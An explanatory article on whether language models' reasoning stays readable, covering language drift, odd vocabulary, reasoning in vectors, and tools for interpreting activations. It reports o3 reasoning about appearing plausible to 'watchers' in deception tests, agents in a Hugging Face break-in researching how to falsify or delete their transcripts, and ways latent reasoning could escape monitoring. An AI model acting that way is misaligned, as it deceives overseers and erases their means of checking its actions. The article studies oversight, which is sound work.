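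Reinforcement learning changes the habits a model learned from human text only when some of its attempts earn more reward than others. He et al. applied it to small transformers that already solved every problem. Every attempt earned the same reward, so the models did not change.

Repeated use without such training may not cause drift either. In the *SCARCE* experiment (2026), coding agents negotiated with one another, and the phrasing of their private reasoning barely changed over four successive runs. The share of new words fell from about 50% to 12%.

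### Two languages at once

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but, according to DeepSeek, slightly reduced performance.

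Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, see this loss as a sign that readable reasoning involves a trade-off. But they also point out that bilingual people mix languages, so mixing may not be drift. A model might have learned it from the notes of people who think in both languages, in which case a penalty would remove some useful habits along with the confusing ones.

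A spelling mistake supports this explanation. In *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 essay, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examines the reasoning of a later model, DeepSeek V3.2. Its occasional Chinese phrases usually fit the context, but one chain of thought has 也不知到 where 也不知道 ("don't know either") would make sense. The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by its sound can easily confuse them. A model does not type, so it probably learned the mistake from human writing.

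Newer models still mix languages in their reasoning. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. A comment on the essay quotes these figures from OpenAI's published description of the model. The foreign words often fitted the English sentences around them but were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

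### Watchers and marinades

The best-known example of odd vocabulary comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In one test for deceptive behaviour, it wrote: "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The watchers are presumably people who might inspect its work. Other passages make no obvious sense, such as "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

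The odd words do not seem to be an attempt at concealment. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary text, but only 6,943 times as common in its reasoning during alignment tests, where it would have had more reason to hide something.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked several words through a stage of o3's training before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" at first, but later used them more often and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be judging it from outside the scenario. The researchers found these words only by reading extensively, because unlike "marinade" they look normal.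 The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

The long repetitions may have a separate cause. A researcher who worked on these tests, commenting on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, attributes the changes in what words meant to reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and the repetitions almost entirely to the safety training that followed.

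It is hard to tell whether newer models reason more legibly. Andresen finds GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 progressively more legible, but published excerpts from GPT-5 contain some of the words that o3 often used. Models also inherit habits from their training text, which often includes the reasoning of earlier models. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "wait", and *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces even this habit to inherited text. A legible chain of thought may therefore result from a legible predecessor or direct correction, so comparing different companies' models reveals little about the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

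### Do the illegible parts do any work?

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compares 14 reasoning models. Higher scores mean less legible reasoning, and R1-Zero scores 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78. The small gap between the first two suggests that DeepSeek's corrections had little effect. However, a commenter who has used R1 extensively finds its reasoning usually readable and doubts the result.

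When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. Yet when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more or less likely to succeed than the others. Jose thinks the odd words may help without carrying meaning, perhaps because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. He also warns that a model may do worse simply because it doesn't normally work from reasoning with gaps.

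Deleting words is therefore not enough to separate the possible explanations. Researchers would also have to replace the odd words, both with meaningless filler and with plain English:

| If the odd words are … | Delete them | Replace them with filler | Translate them into plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| compression | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy holds, but the text gets longer |
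| leftover noise | accuracy holds | accuracy holds | nothing to translate |
| words with a private function | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy holds at about the same length |
| pauses that add passes or break a loop | accuracy falls | accuracy holds | nothing to translate |

Researchers should make the same changes to ordinary words as a control, to measure how much any interference disturbs the model. They would also need to check the translations, because a wrong one would lower accuracy under any explanation in which the words have a meaning. Published results cover only parts of this test.

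Compression is the least supported explanation so far. DeepSeek V3.2 shortens names in logic puzzles, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and each full word takes one. A passage that 1a3orn examined had 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model also drops verbs such as "is", which saves tokens and may be a response to the length penalty in its training. Its style is clipped like human notes, but its abbreviations are not an efficient new code. This evidence comes from a few passages by one model.

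Training could plausibly leave noise in a model's reasoning because it rewards whole attempts. If a model writes gibberish and then happens to answer correctly, the gibberish becomes slightly more likely along with the useful steps. Researchers at Meta saw something like this while training a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined at first, but it could increase later when some successful attempts contained it. Jose's deletion result is evidence that the shorthand is not pure noise, but for the reason he gives, it is weak evidence.

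Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study is the best evidence for private functions, since "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to recognizable things. The study does not show that the model needed those particular words. Different explanations may also apply to different words in the same chain of thought, or to the same word at different times, if a word that began as noise later gained a use.

### Drift on unfamiliar problems

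Sullivan and Koller tested drift directly by training three small models on school arithmetic problems. They trained each model both by reinforcement learning and by imitation of written solutions, with five runs of each method. They then cut the models' reasoning short at different points and had three other language models guess the answer that would follow, without seeing the question. They counted the reasoning as less legible if the guesses were poor.

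Reinforcement learning made Llama and Gemma less legible than imitation did, even at similar accuracy, but it made almost no difference to Qwen. Before training, Qwen already solved about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama solved about 8% and Gemma 3%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. This fits the finding that training stops changing a model once it solves every problem, but with only three models, other differences between them could explain the result.

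Different runs of the same model also drifted in different directions. For Llama and Gemma, models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation. If training were pushing them towards one most efficient language, they should have become more alike. Either accidental habits or private conventions would explain the result better.

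The drift could also make the text longer. One problem was to find the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. The imitation-trained Llama model solved it in two short lines. The other version also reached $70, but it took several sentences and mistakenly called the grooming price "the cost of the dog".

To test whether the text affected the answer, Sullivan and Koller replaced each chain with one of similar length from another question. The original answer became much less likely in most cases. But the replacement also contained the wrong numbers, so this test does not show whether the unusual phrasing mattered.

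### Must correction cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They measure drift, averaged over questions, as

Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / π(t))

where t runs over all combinations of reasoning and answer, P(t) is the probability of that combination in human language, and π(t) is its probability for the model. If people sometimes give a certain wrong answer and the model almost never does, π(t) is close to zero and the sum becomes large. A model that never made a mistake would have infinite drift, even if it reasoned in perfect English.

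The theorem therefore does not show that readable reasoning reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote typical human reasoning and still gave right answers to problems most people get wrong, it would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write out, in plain English, the correct reasoning that people seldom find. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem experimentally, so the slight loss that DeepSeek measured is better evidence that correction reduces performance.

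## Reasoning and communicating in vectors instead of text

Even the strangest passages in o3's chains of thought consist of tokens, so anyone with the transcript can see them. In latent reasoning, a model uses vectors instead of those tokens and leaves no such transcript. Two models can also exchange vectors. Many people call both practices neuralese, but the word has changed its meaning several times, and a recent warning from Microsoft is more alarming under some meanings than others.

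### A word with several meanings

*Translating Neuralese* (2017), by Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein, introduced the word "neuralese" for the lists of numbers that small neural agents learned to send one another when trained to cooperate. These agents had never learned a human language. Baronchelli notes that the name was tentative at first ("we might call").

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, applied the word "neuralese" to reasoning. In the scenario, "neuralese recurrence and memory" lets a model think for longer without writing its thoughts down. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, describes this as the point in the story where people lose the ability to oversee AI. Later in 2025, a research agenda on monitoring distinguished neuralese from encoded reasoning, which is text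 that people cannot interpret correctly. Encoded reasoning includes linguistic drift and second messages hidden in ordinary sentences. Because o3's "marinade" is text, it is not neuralese by this definition.

Microsoft's report of 8 December 2026 uses "neuralese" much more broadly. According to Baronchelli, it covers any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. The instruction "@D8fB" from the alien-patient experiment would count, although it is a string of typed characters. Press coverage is divided. Scribner explains neuralese as vectors, while the Dominican Republic Post's *What is neuralese, the AI ‘language’ Microsoft is warning about?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, also includes shorthand that machines invent.

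The narrower meaning is more useful for technical questions, because replacing words with vectors requires changing how the system works, whereas developing shorthand does not.

### Feeding the vector back in

An ordinary language model uses its final vector h to choose one token, and only that token's own vector enters the first layer at the next position. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token during reasoning and feeds h straight back into the first layer. This works because h has as many entries as a token's vector. A marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and after a fixed number of vectors, a second marker switches it back to ordinary text.

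A pretrained model has never received such vectors as input, so it needs further training. Coconut first trains the model on written solutions, then replaces the first written step with a vector, then the first two steps with two vectors, and so on. Training scores the model only on the remaining text and never compares a vector with the step it replaced, so the vector may represent something quite different.

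*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a 2025 method in which a model that reasons in vectors learns to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words, at specific reasoning steps.

### How much a vector could carry

A Llama 3 token carries at most 17 bits, while the final vector used to predict that token takes up 131,072 bits in the 70B model, about 7,700 times as much.

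This figure is the vector's storage capacity, and a network uses far less of it, partly because the last digits of each entry are mostly noise. Suppose a vector encodes 50 active features out of a million possible ones, each at one of 16 strengths. Identifying the 50 active features takes about 780 bits and recording their strengths takes 200, so the vector holds roughly 1,000 bits, about the same as 58 tokens. The 50 and the million are made up, but any code in which few features are active at once would fall far short of 131,072 bits. Some of those features would matter only for choosing the next word.

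When a model writes a token, the rest of the information in its vector remains available to later positions, but their early layers cannot use what the late layers at earlier positions have just computed. Feeding vectors back into the model removes this limit, so its main benefit may be longer chains of unwritten steps rather than greater bandwidth.

### What Coconut achieved

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic puzzles. They designed one set, ProsQA, to require planning. Each puzzle gives a network of relationships between concepts, and the model has to find a path through it to the right answer. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets, counting each vector as one token:

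| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.5% (2) | 93.8% (3) | 76.7% (8) |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25) | 98.8% (93) | 77.5% (49) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8) | 99.8% (9) | 97.0% (14) |
| Steps removed, nothing in their place | 30.0% (2) | 99.8% (3) | 98.2% (8) |

Reasoning in vectors worked much better than no reasoning on arithmetic, but worse than reasoning in words. It worked far better than words on ProsQA, where the model that wrote out its reasoning often committed to a wrong path early, then added a link that was not in the puzzle or ended at the wrong target.

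The last row shows an earlier method that also removes the written steps one by one during training but puts no vectors in their place. It did just as well as Coconut on ProsQA, so Coconut's gain there probably came from the gradual training rather than from the vectors. Only the arithmetic results suggest that the vectors themselves helped, where the advantage was four percentage points.

With GPT-2, CODI later did about as well as written reasoning on school arithmetic, but with a Llama model of one billion weights it did somewhat worse. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* applied both methods to models of up to four billion weights, which are still small. Nobody appears to have published evidence that feeding vectors back beats written reasoning in a model near the frontier.

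### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues also examined how Coconut solves ProsQA by switching the model back to text early and looking at which step it would write next. After the first vectors, the model still gave probability to several branches, and later it narrowed them down. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because an ordinary model that is unsure of its next word also gives several words some probability. The difference is that Coconut can carry the alternatives into the next step.

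A theoretical paper by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) shows how one vector could carry out such a search. Suppose that the links are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → E and E → G, and the question is whether G can be reached from A:

| Step | Text that follows one path | Vector that holds a sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | A + B + C |
| 2 | B to D, a dead end | A + B + C + D + E |
| 3 | back to A, then C | A + B + C + D + E + G |
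| 4 | C to E | |
| 5 | E to G | |

At each step, attention finds every link that starts from a node in the sum and adds the node at the other end. Zhu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers can do this, and that it needs no more steps than there are links in the longest of the shortest routes between nodes. The best known method for a transformer of fixed depth that writes tokens takes about n² steps for n nodes, though this doesn't prove that text needs that many. A model could also write out every node it has reached so far, using one token per node.

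The sum can hold only a limited number of paths, because the nodes interfere with one another, as any features in superposition do. In GPT-2's vectors, which have 768 entries, eight nodes cause interference of about 10% of one node's strength, which is harmless. But if every node leads to three new ones, the tenth step adds 59,049 nodes, and the interference would be almost nine times as strong as the signal for any one of them. The model would have to discard most branches, and would need a way to estimate which ones were promising.

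### Loops inside the model

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one in 2025 with 3.5 billion weights and trained it on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, four layers form the loop and two more prepare the output. In each round, the loop receives its previous result and the original input. With 32 rounds, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. The number of rounds varied during training, so a user can choose more rounds for a harder question.

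Later that year, researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. They reported that models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests. This evidence is stronger than any available for Coconut, and it suggests that looping can help smaller models perform better.

Looping is also easier to train at scale. When an ordinary transformer trains on a text of 4,000 tokens, it processes all the positions at once. A looped model can do the same, repeating some layers at every position. If each position needed the final vector of the one before it, as in Coconut's reasoning mode, the model would have to make 4,000 passes one after another. Coconut avoids most of these sequential passes by using only a few vectors per question, but long chains of vectors would require many.

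A looped model does more hidden computation per token than an ordinary model. It still has to output a token before it starts computing at the next position, so it looks like an ordinary model from the outside.

### Vectors as messages

The same idea works between models. In CIPHER, a 2023 method that Chau Pham and colleagues tested in debates between language models, the sender averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of drawing one token. If it gives "even" a probability of 60% and "odd" 40%, it sends 0.6 times the vector for "even" plus 0.4 times the vector for "odd", so the message also conveys the sender's confidence. Both models must have the same table of token vectors.

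Models can also share their caches, the vectors they have stored for earlier positions. A model that receives another's cache can continue as if it had read the text itself. Jiaru Zou and colleagues combined this with Coconut-style reasoning in LatentMAS, a system of cooperating agents that needs no additional training. According to Scribner, the agents finished tasks four times faster than agents that wrote to one another, with 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and, in the best case, 14.6% higher accuracy. The speedup is more meaningful than the reduction in tokens, which is partly due to vectors not being counted as tokens.

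LatentMAS works without training because its agents run on the same model. When agents run on different models, one model's cache must be converted into a form the other can use. Cache-to-Cache, another 2025 method, trains a small network to do this. It was more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast, but each new pair of models needs its own network. Caches are also large, at 328 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, so they suit agents in the same data centre much better than agents that communicate over the internet.

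### How long a model can reason without writing

Whether any of this defeats monitoring depends on how much reasoning a model can do between two pieces of readable text. In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through a readable intermediate step such as a token in its chain of thought.

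Take Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba with 94 layers. Counting three successive operations for attention and two for the MLP, each layer has five. The exact numbers depend on what counts as one operation, but the comparison between designs doesn't depend much on it:

| Design | Longest unreadable chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, however long its chain of thought | 94 × 5 = 470 |
| Every layer runs twice before each token | 2 × 470 = 940 |
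| 1,000 passes, with vectors fed back between them | 1,000 × 470 = 470,000 |

The limit stays the same in the first two designs no matter how long the model works, but grows with every vector in the third.

Coconut, an early demonstration of neuralese, used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and performs 60 serial operations per pass. With six vectors, it makes seven passes before it writes anything, for a total of 420 operations. Qwen3-235B performs more than that before writing a single ordinary token, so Coconut had less room for hidden reasoning than a large conventional model. Any danger would come from long chains of vectors in large models. For one of his forecasting questions, the safety researcher Fabien Roger set the limit of today's text-based approach at 100,000 heavy serial operations without text in between.

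Opaque serial depth is an upper limit, so it does not show how much of that depth a model uses. It also leaves out width, the amount of computation a model does in parallel. Without writing anything, GPT-5.5 can answer some questions that take a person three minutes, and it presumably does much of that work in parallel. The measure is also accurate only if people can read the text, so a model that reasoned in private shorthand would have a greater opaque depth than its architecture implies. A model that updated its weights as it worked could also carry unreadable information from one task to the next, although long chains of reasoning would still have to pass through text.

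### Would developers gain by switching?

The argument that text discards nearly everything in a vector is weaker than it looks, because tokens may keep most of what matters. A narrow channel can even help, because the early layers can specialize in reading words instead of dealing with everything left over from the previous step. A model that can use both vectors and text could in principle do everything a text-only model can, and more, but it has to learn the additional abilities in training, and so far this has rarely happened.

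A better argument is that developers now devote a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Passing vectors from position to position is a serious handicap in pretraining, where transformers learn from whole texts in parallel. The handicap is smaller in reinforcement learning, since even a text-based model has to produce its attempts one token at a time. Pretraining used to take about a hundred times as much computing power as later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in 2025 implied that the two had become about equal. If this trend continues, training models to use vectors will take relatively less computing power. But a model still has to be pretrained somehow, and converting it afterwards takes additional computing power, which might exceed any savings when people use it.

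Some people report thinking without an inner voice, which is sometimes cited as evidence that reasoning doesn't require words. A study of 11 patients also found no correlation between impaired inner speech and poorer executive function or attention, but the sample was tiny and the study tested inner speech only through silent rhyming. Most people think in words at least some of the time, and they write things down when a problem gets hard.

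The most obvious reason to keep text is the amount of it available for training. Books, websites and the output of earlier models contain many examples of problems worked through in words, and no comparable collection of vector reasoning exists. Methods such as CODI partly address this by using written reasoning to teach a model to reason in vectors. This could make a model faster at reasoning it could already do, but it is less clear how it would make the model reason better than its teacher.

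Time is also a constraint, because training runs rarely last longer than about six months. If loops make each pass take ten times as long, the developer can fit in only a tenth as many successive updates. Larger batches can make up for this only up to a certain size. The extra computation could still be worthwhile if the model learned more from each example. The Ouro results suggest that a few loops can be worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about hundreds.

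Readable reasoning is also useful commercially. Users can see why a model misunderstood them and change their instructions, and developers can find out what their training has failed to teach. Companies would probably give up these benefits, as well as the safety benefits, for a large enough improvement in performance. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly called readable chains of thought a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity, as Hashim (2026) recalls in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Their statement creates some pressure not to be the first to abandon text, but it isn't binding.

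The failures so far are also evidence against a rapid switch to reasoning in vectors. Researchers have known since 1994 that training signals tend to become unstable as they travel back through long chains of recurrent steps. Geiping and colleagues avoided this by sending the signal back through only the last few steps. That works when the steps all do similar work, but it would be less reliable if an early step contained a decision that mattered much later.

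Long chains of vectors seem to face more serious obstacles than a few loops, which keep training parallel and can reduce costs right away. Forecasters were divided in late 2025. One prediction market put the chance that the first transformative AI systems would mainly use text at 47%, and the forecast in another was that the first model with neuralese recurrence would be publicly released in October 2027.

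### What is known about Astra

Looping may already be in commercial use. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days, first to selected organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

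Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses “recurrent depth”?*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which nearly confirms that Astra uses recurrence. But OpenAI did not publish the design at the time, and a week later Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors".

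If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra belongs in the second row of the table above, or below it. It can do up to twice as much sequential computation before each token as GPT-4 could in 2023. It has to write text to carry out any longer computation, so it doesn't use neuralese in the sense of *AI 2027*.

Astra may still be harder to monitor than earlier models. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought. Looping might be responsible, but even before Astra, models were getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Separating these causes would require comparing versions of the model with and without loops.

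Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent Astra sets than about its own reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. These experts fear that competitors will copy the technique and add more loops until none of the reasoning is readable. This is plausible because developers can add loops gradually, with no obvious stopping point. A published limit on opaque serial depth could provide one, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a rough, voluntary version of such a limit.

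As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that any deployed frontier model reasons in long chains of vectors, or that deployed agents send one another vectors instead of text.

### What Microsoft documented

This makes it surprising that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in *AI safety can't wait* (2026) that AI agents are beginning to communicate in "language that humans don't understand, called neuralese". The sentence made headlines around the world. Scribner observes that Smith did not specify which agents do this or how widespread it is, and that researchers have seen neuralese only in controlled experiments. Modern Robotics' *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026) makes the same criticism of Microsoft as a whole.

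The claim is defensible under the broad definition in Microsoft's report, because agents have developed codes and local word meanings in experiments and simulated towns. But most readers will have understood Smith to mean that agents in use today exchange vectors, and he gave no example of that.

But in the report's best-documented case, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the agents wrote to one another in text, and investigators pieced together what had happened by reading those messages and the agents' reasoning. The agents also researched how to falsify or delete their transcripts, which Baronchelli says the report cites as a reason to collect independent evidence of what agents do. Had the agents used neuralese, investigators would still have had records of what they did on the servers, so the reprinted Al Jazeera article goes too far in concluding that the breach would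 have been impossible to understand. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, said more cautiously that the investigation "would have been much more challenging".

Smith also wrote that developers are building models that increasingly reason internally, which makes their inferences hard to monitor. This claim has better support. The decline reported for Astra and models' growing ability to answer without a chain of thought both fit it, and neither requires agents to have their own language.

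Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. If "neuralese" means vectors, engineers can check compliance by inspecting the program, because a model can't feed vectors back to itself or send them to another model unless someone has built a path for them. If it means anything people can't understand, the rule also covers drift and private vocabulary, which can develop without any change to the program, so Microsoft would have to keep testing whether people still interpret its models' words correctly.

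## Reading a network's representations in human terms

People could oversee reasoning in vectors only if they could translate it. Translation would also help with ordinary models, whose vectors contain much information that never appears in their text. Translators of human languages can learn from parallel texts, such as debates published in both English and French, but no such texts exist for a network's vectors because nobody is fluent in both the vectors and English. Researchers therefore need another way to check whether a translation is correct.

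### When two messages mean the same

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein count two messages as equivalent if they leave a listener with the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. They trained small agents that sent one another vectors of 64 numbers during cooperative games, and collected words and phrases that people had used for the same tasks. Their method works out what a listener should believe after each vector and each phrase, then translates a vector into the phrase that leads to the most similar beliefs.

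Let x be a situation the speaker might be in. Let B(x) be the probability that a listener assigns to x after a message z, and B′(x) the probability after a possible translation z′. The mismatch between the two messages is

q(z, z′) = average over contexts of Σ B(x) × ln(B(x) / B′(x))

where the sum runs over all situations x. The context is what the listener can already see, and contexts in which speakers tend to use both messages count for more. If the two messages always produce identical beliefs, the mismatch is zero.

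Here is a version of one of their examples, with made-up numbers. The agents' vector almost always means the hexagon, but the human language can only distinguish shapes with few sides from shapes with many:

| Message | Large triangle | Large hexagon | Small octagon | Mismatch with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' vector | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 |
| "many sides" | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.48 |
| "few sides" | 96% | 2% | 2% | 3.32 |

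"Many sides" is clearly the better translation. But suppose the listener only has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Few sides" then leads to the right lever, while "many sides" is hardly better than chance. A translator that maximized the listener's success would choose "few sides" and leave the listener convinced that the shape was a triangle. Andreas and colleagues translate by matching beliefs instead, because they want people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

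They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward under this choice, compared with one who speaks the agents' language. This bound is 0.2 for a mismatch of 0.02, but 0.98 for the 0.48 in the table, which is almost the whole range of possible rewards.

In games where the listener had to pick out a colour or a picture of a bird, translating messages by matching beliefs worked better than choosing the phrase people most often used in the same situations. A driving game, in which two cars that cannot see each other have to avoid a collision, was much harder. A simulated human listener used a translated message to decide which of two situations an agent was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random phrases and 77% for messages that people wrote.

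The method can only choose among phrases that people have already used. It also needs people who communicate about the same situations as the agents. A vector halfway through a language model's computation has no human counterpart, so later methods have had to rely on other evidence that a translation is right.

### Testing for one property

A probe is a small program trained to detect one property in activation vectors. Researchers record a network's vectors for texts whose properties they know, fit the probe to some of these vectors and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. For the toy word vectors used earlier, the rule "second number minus first number" gives 1.2 for *jump* and 0.9 for *chases*, but −2.3 for *dogs* and −0.5 for *cats*. A threshold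 of zero separates the verbs from the nouns.

A probe can miss a simple representation because researchers trained it to detect the wrong property. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were bad at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece, although more complicated probes succeeded. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked very well when trained to detect whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

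A successful probe can also mislead. If it is flexible enough, it may learn to compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the network. To test for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested in 2019 that researchers also train the probe on arbitrary labels, which the network is not expected to represent. If the probe learns those almost as well, its success with the real property is weak evidence that the network represents it. The network may also contain information that it never uses, so researchers have to intervene on the network to test whether it uses what the probe finds.

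Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that a more flexible tool consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes, even after extra training on narrow tasks. The flexible tool's advantage is that it can answer questions it wasn't trained on.

### Asking a language model about a vector

Later work built on two methods from 2024. Patchscopes inserts a recorded vector into a language model's prompt and lets the model continue from there, without any special training. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about vectors, using cases with known answers. For example, the vectors might come from a conversation in which the assistant was told to act like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone.

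Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a much wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that reads both text and vectors. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds a recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

h ← h + |h| × v / |v|

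The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the assistant's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens from before or after the passage that produced the vectors.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. Other models had learned invented facts about fictional people. When the prompt contained only a person's name, oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. An untrained open model got about 5%. These scores are low, but they show that the oracles can find information that is not in the input text.

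Such cases matter because an oracle can otherwise get the right answer by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text behind the vectors and answering from that. Its answer would then reveal nothing that a person couldn't learn by reading the text. Oracles also tend to be vague, and they answer even when the vectors contain little relevant information, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

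Bauer and colleagues reduced these problems by using vectors from the first part of a chain of thought and asking questions about the rest. They also raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3% by asking for a secret word ten times and keeping only answers given at least eight times, but this left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Repeating a question also cannot remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read (2026)* warns that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, which repeated questions would be unlikely to reveal.

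### Descriptions that have to rebuild the vector

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns a vector h into a short description in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ as close as possible to h. Their score is

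1 − (average squared error of ĥ ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

and for three Claude models it reached 0.6 to 0.8. Between a fifth and two fifths of the variation therefore did not survive the trip through English.

This score doesn't require the English to be meaningful, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude and penalized the verbalizer for moving away from that style. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

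The descriptions helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that some prompts had been translated into English while their responses were still in the original languages.

Descriptions also contain many false details. One, for a text about Korean historical records, included a source that the text did not mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Each description takes up to about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

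Later work has tried to make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another model reward true claims and penalize false ones. This worked well in a short final stage of training, but the descriptions became vague when it was used throughout. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, scored a description by the whole range of vectors it is compatible with instead of one best guess. This slowed the growth of invented claims during training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between a secret-keeping model's vectors and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

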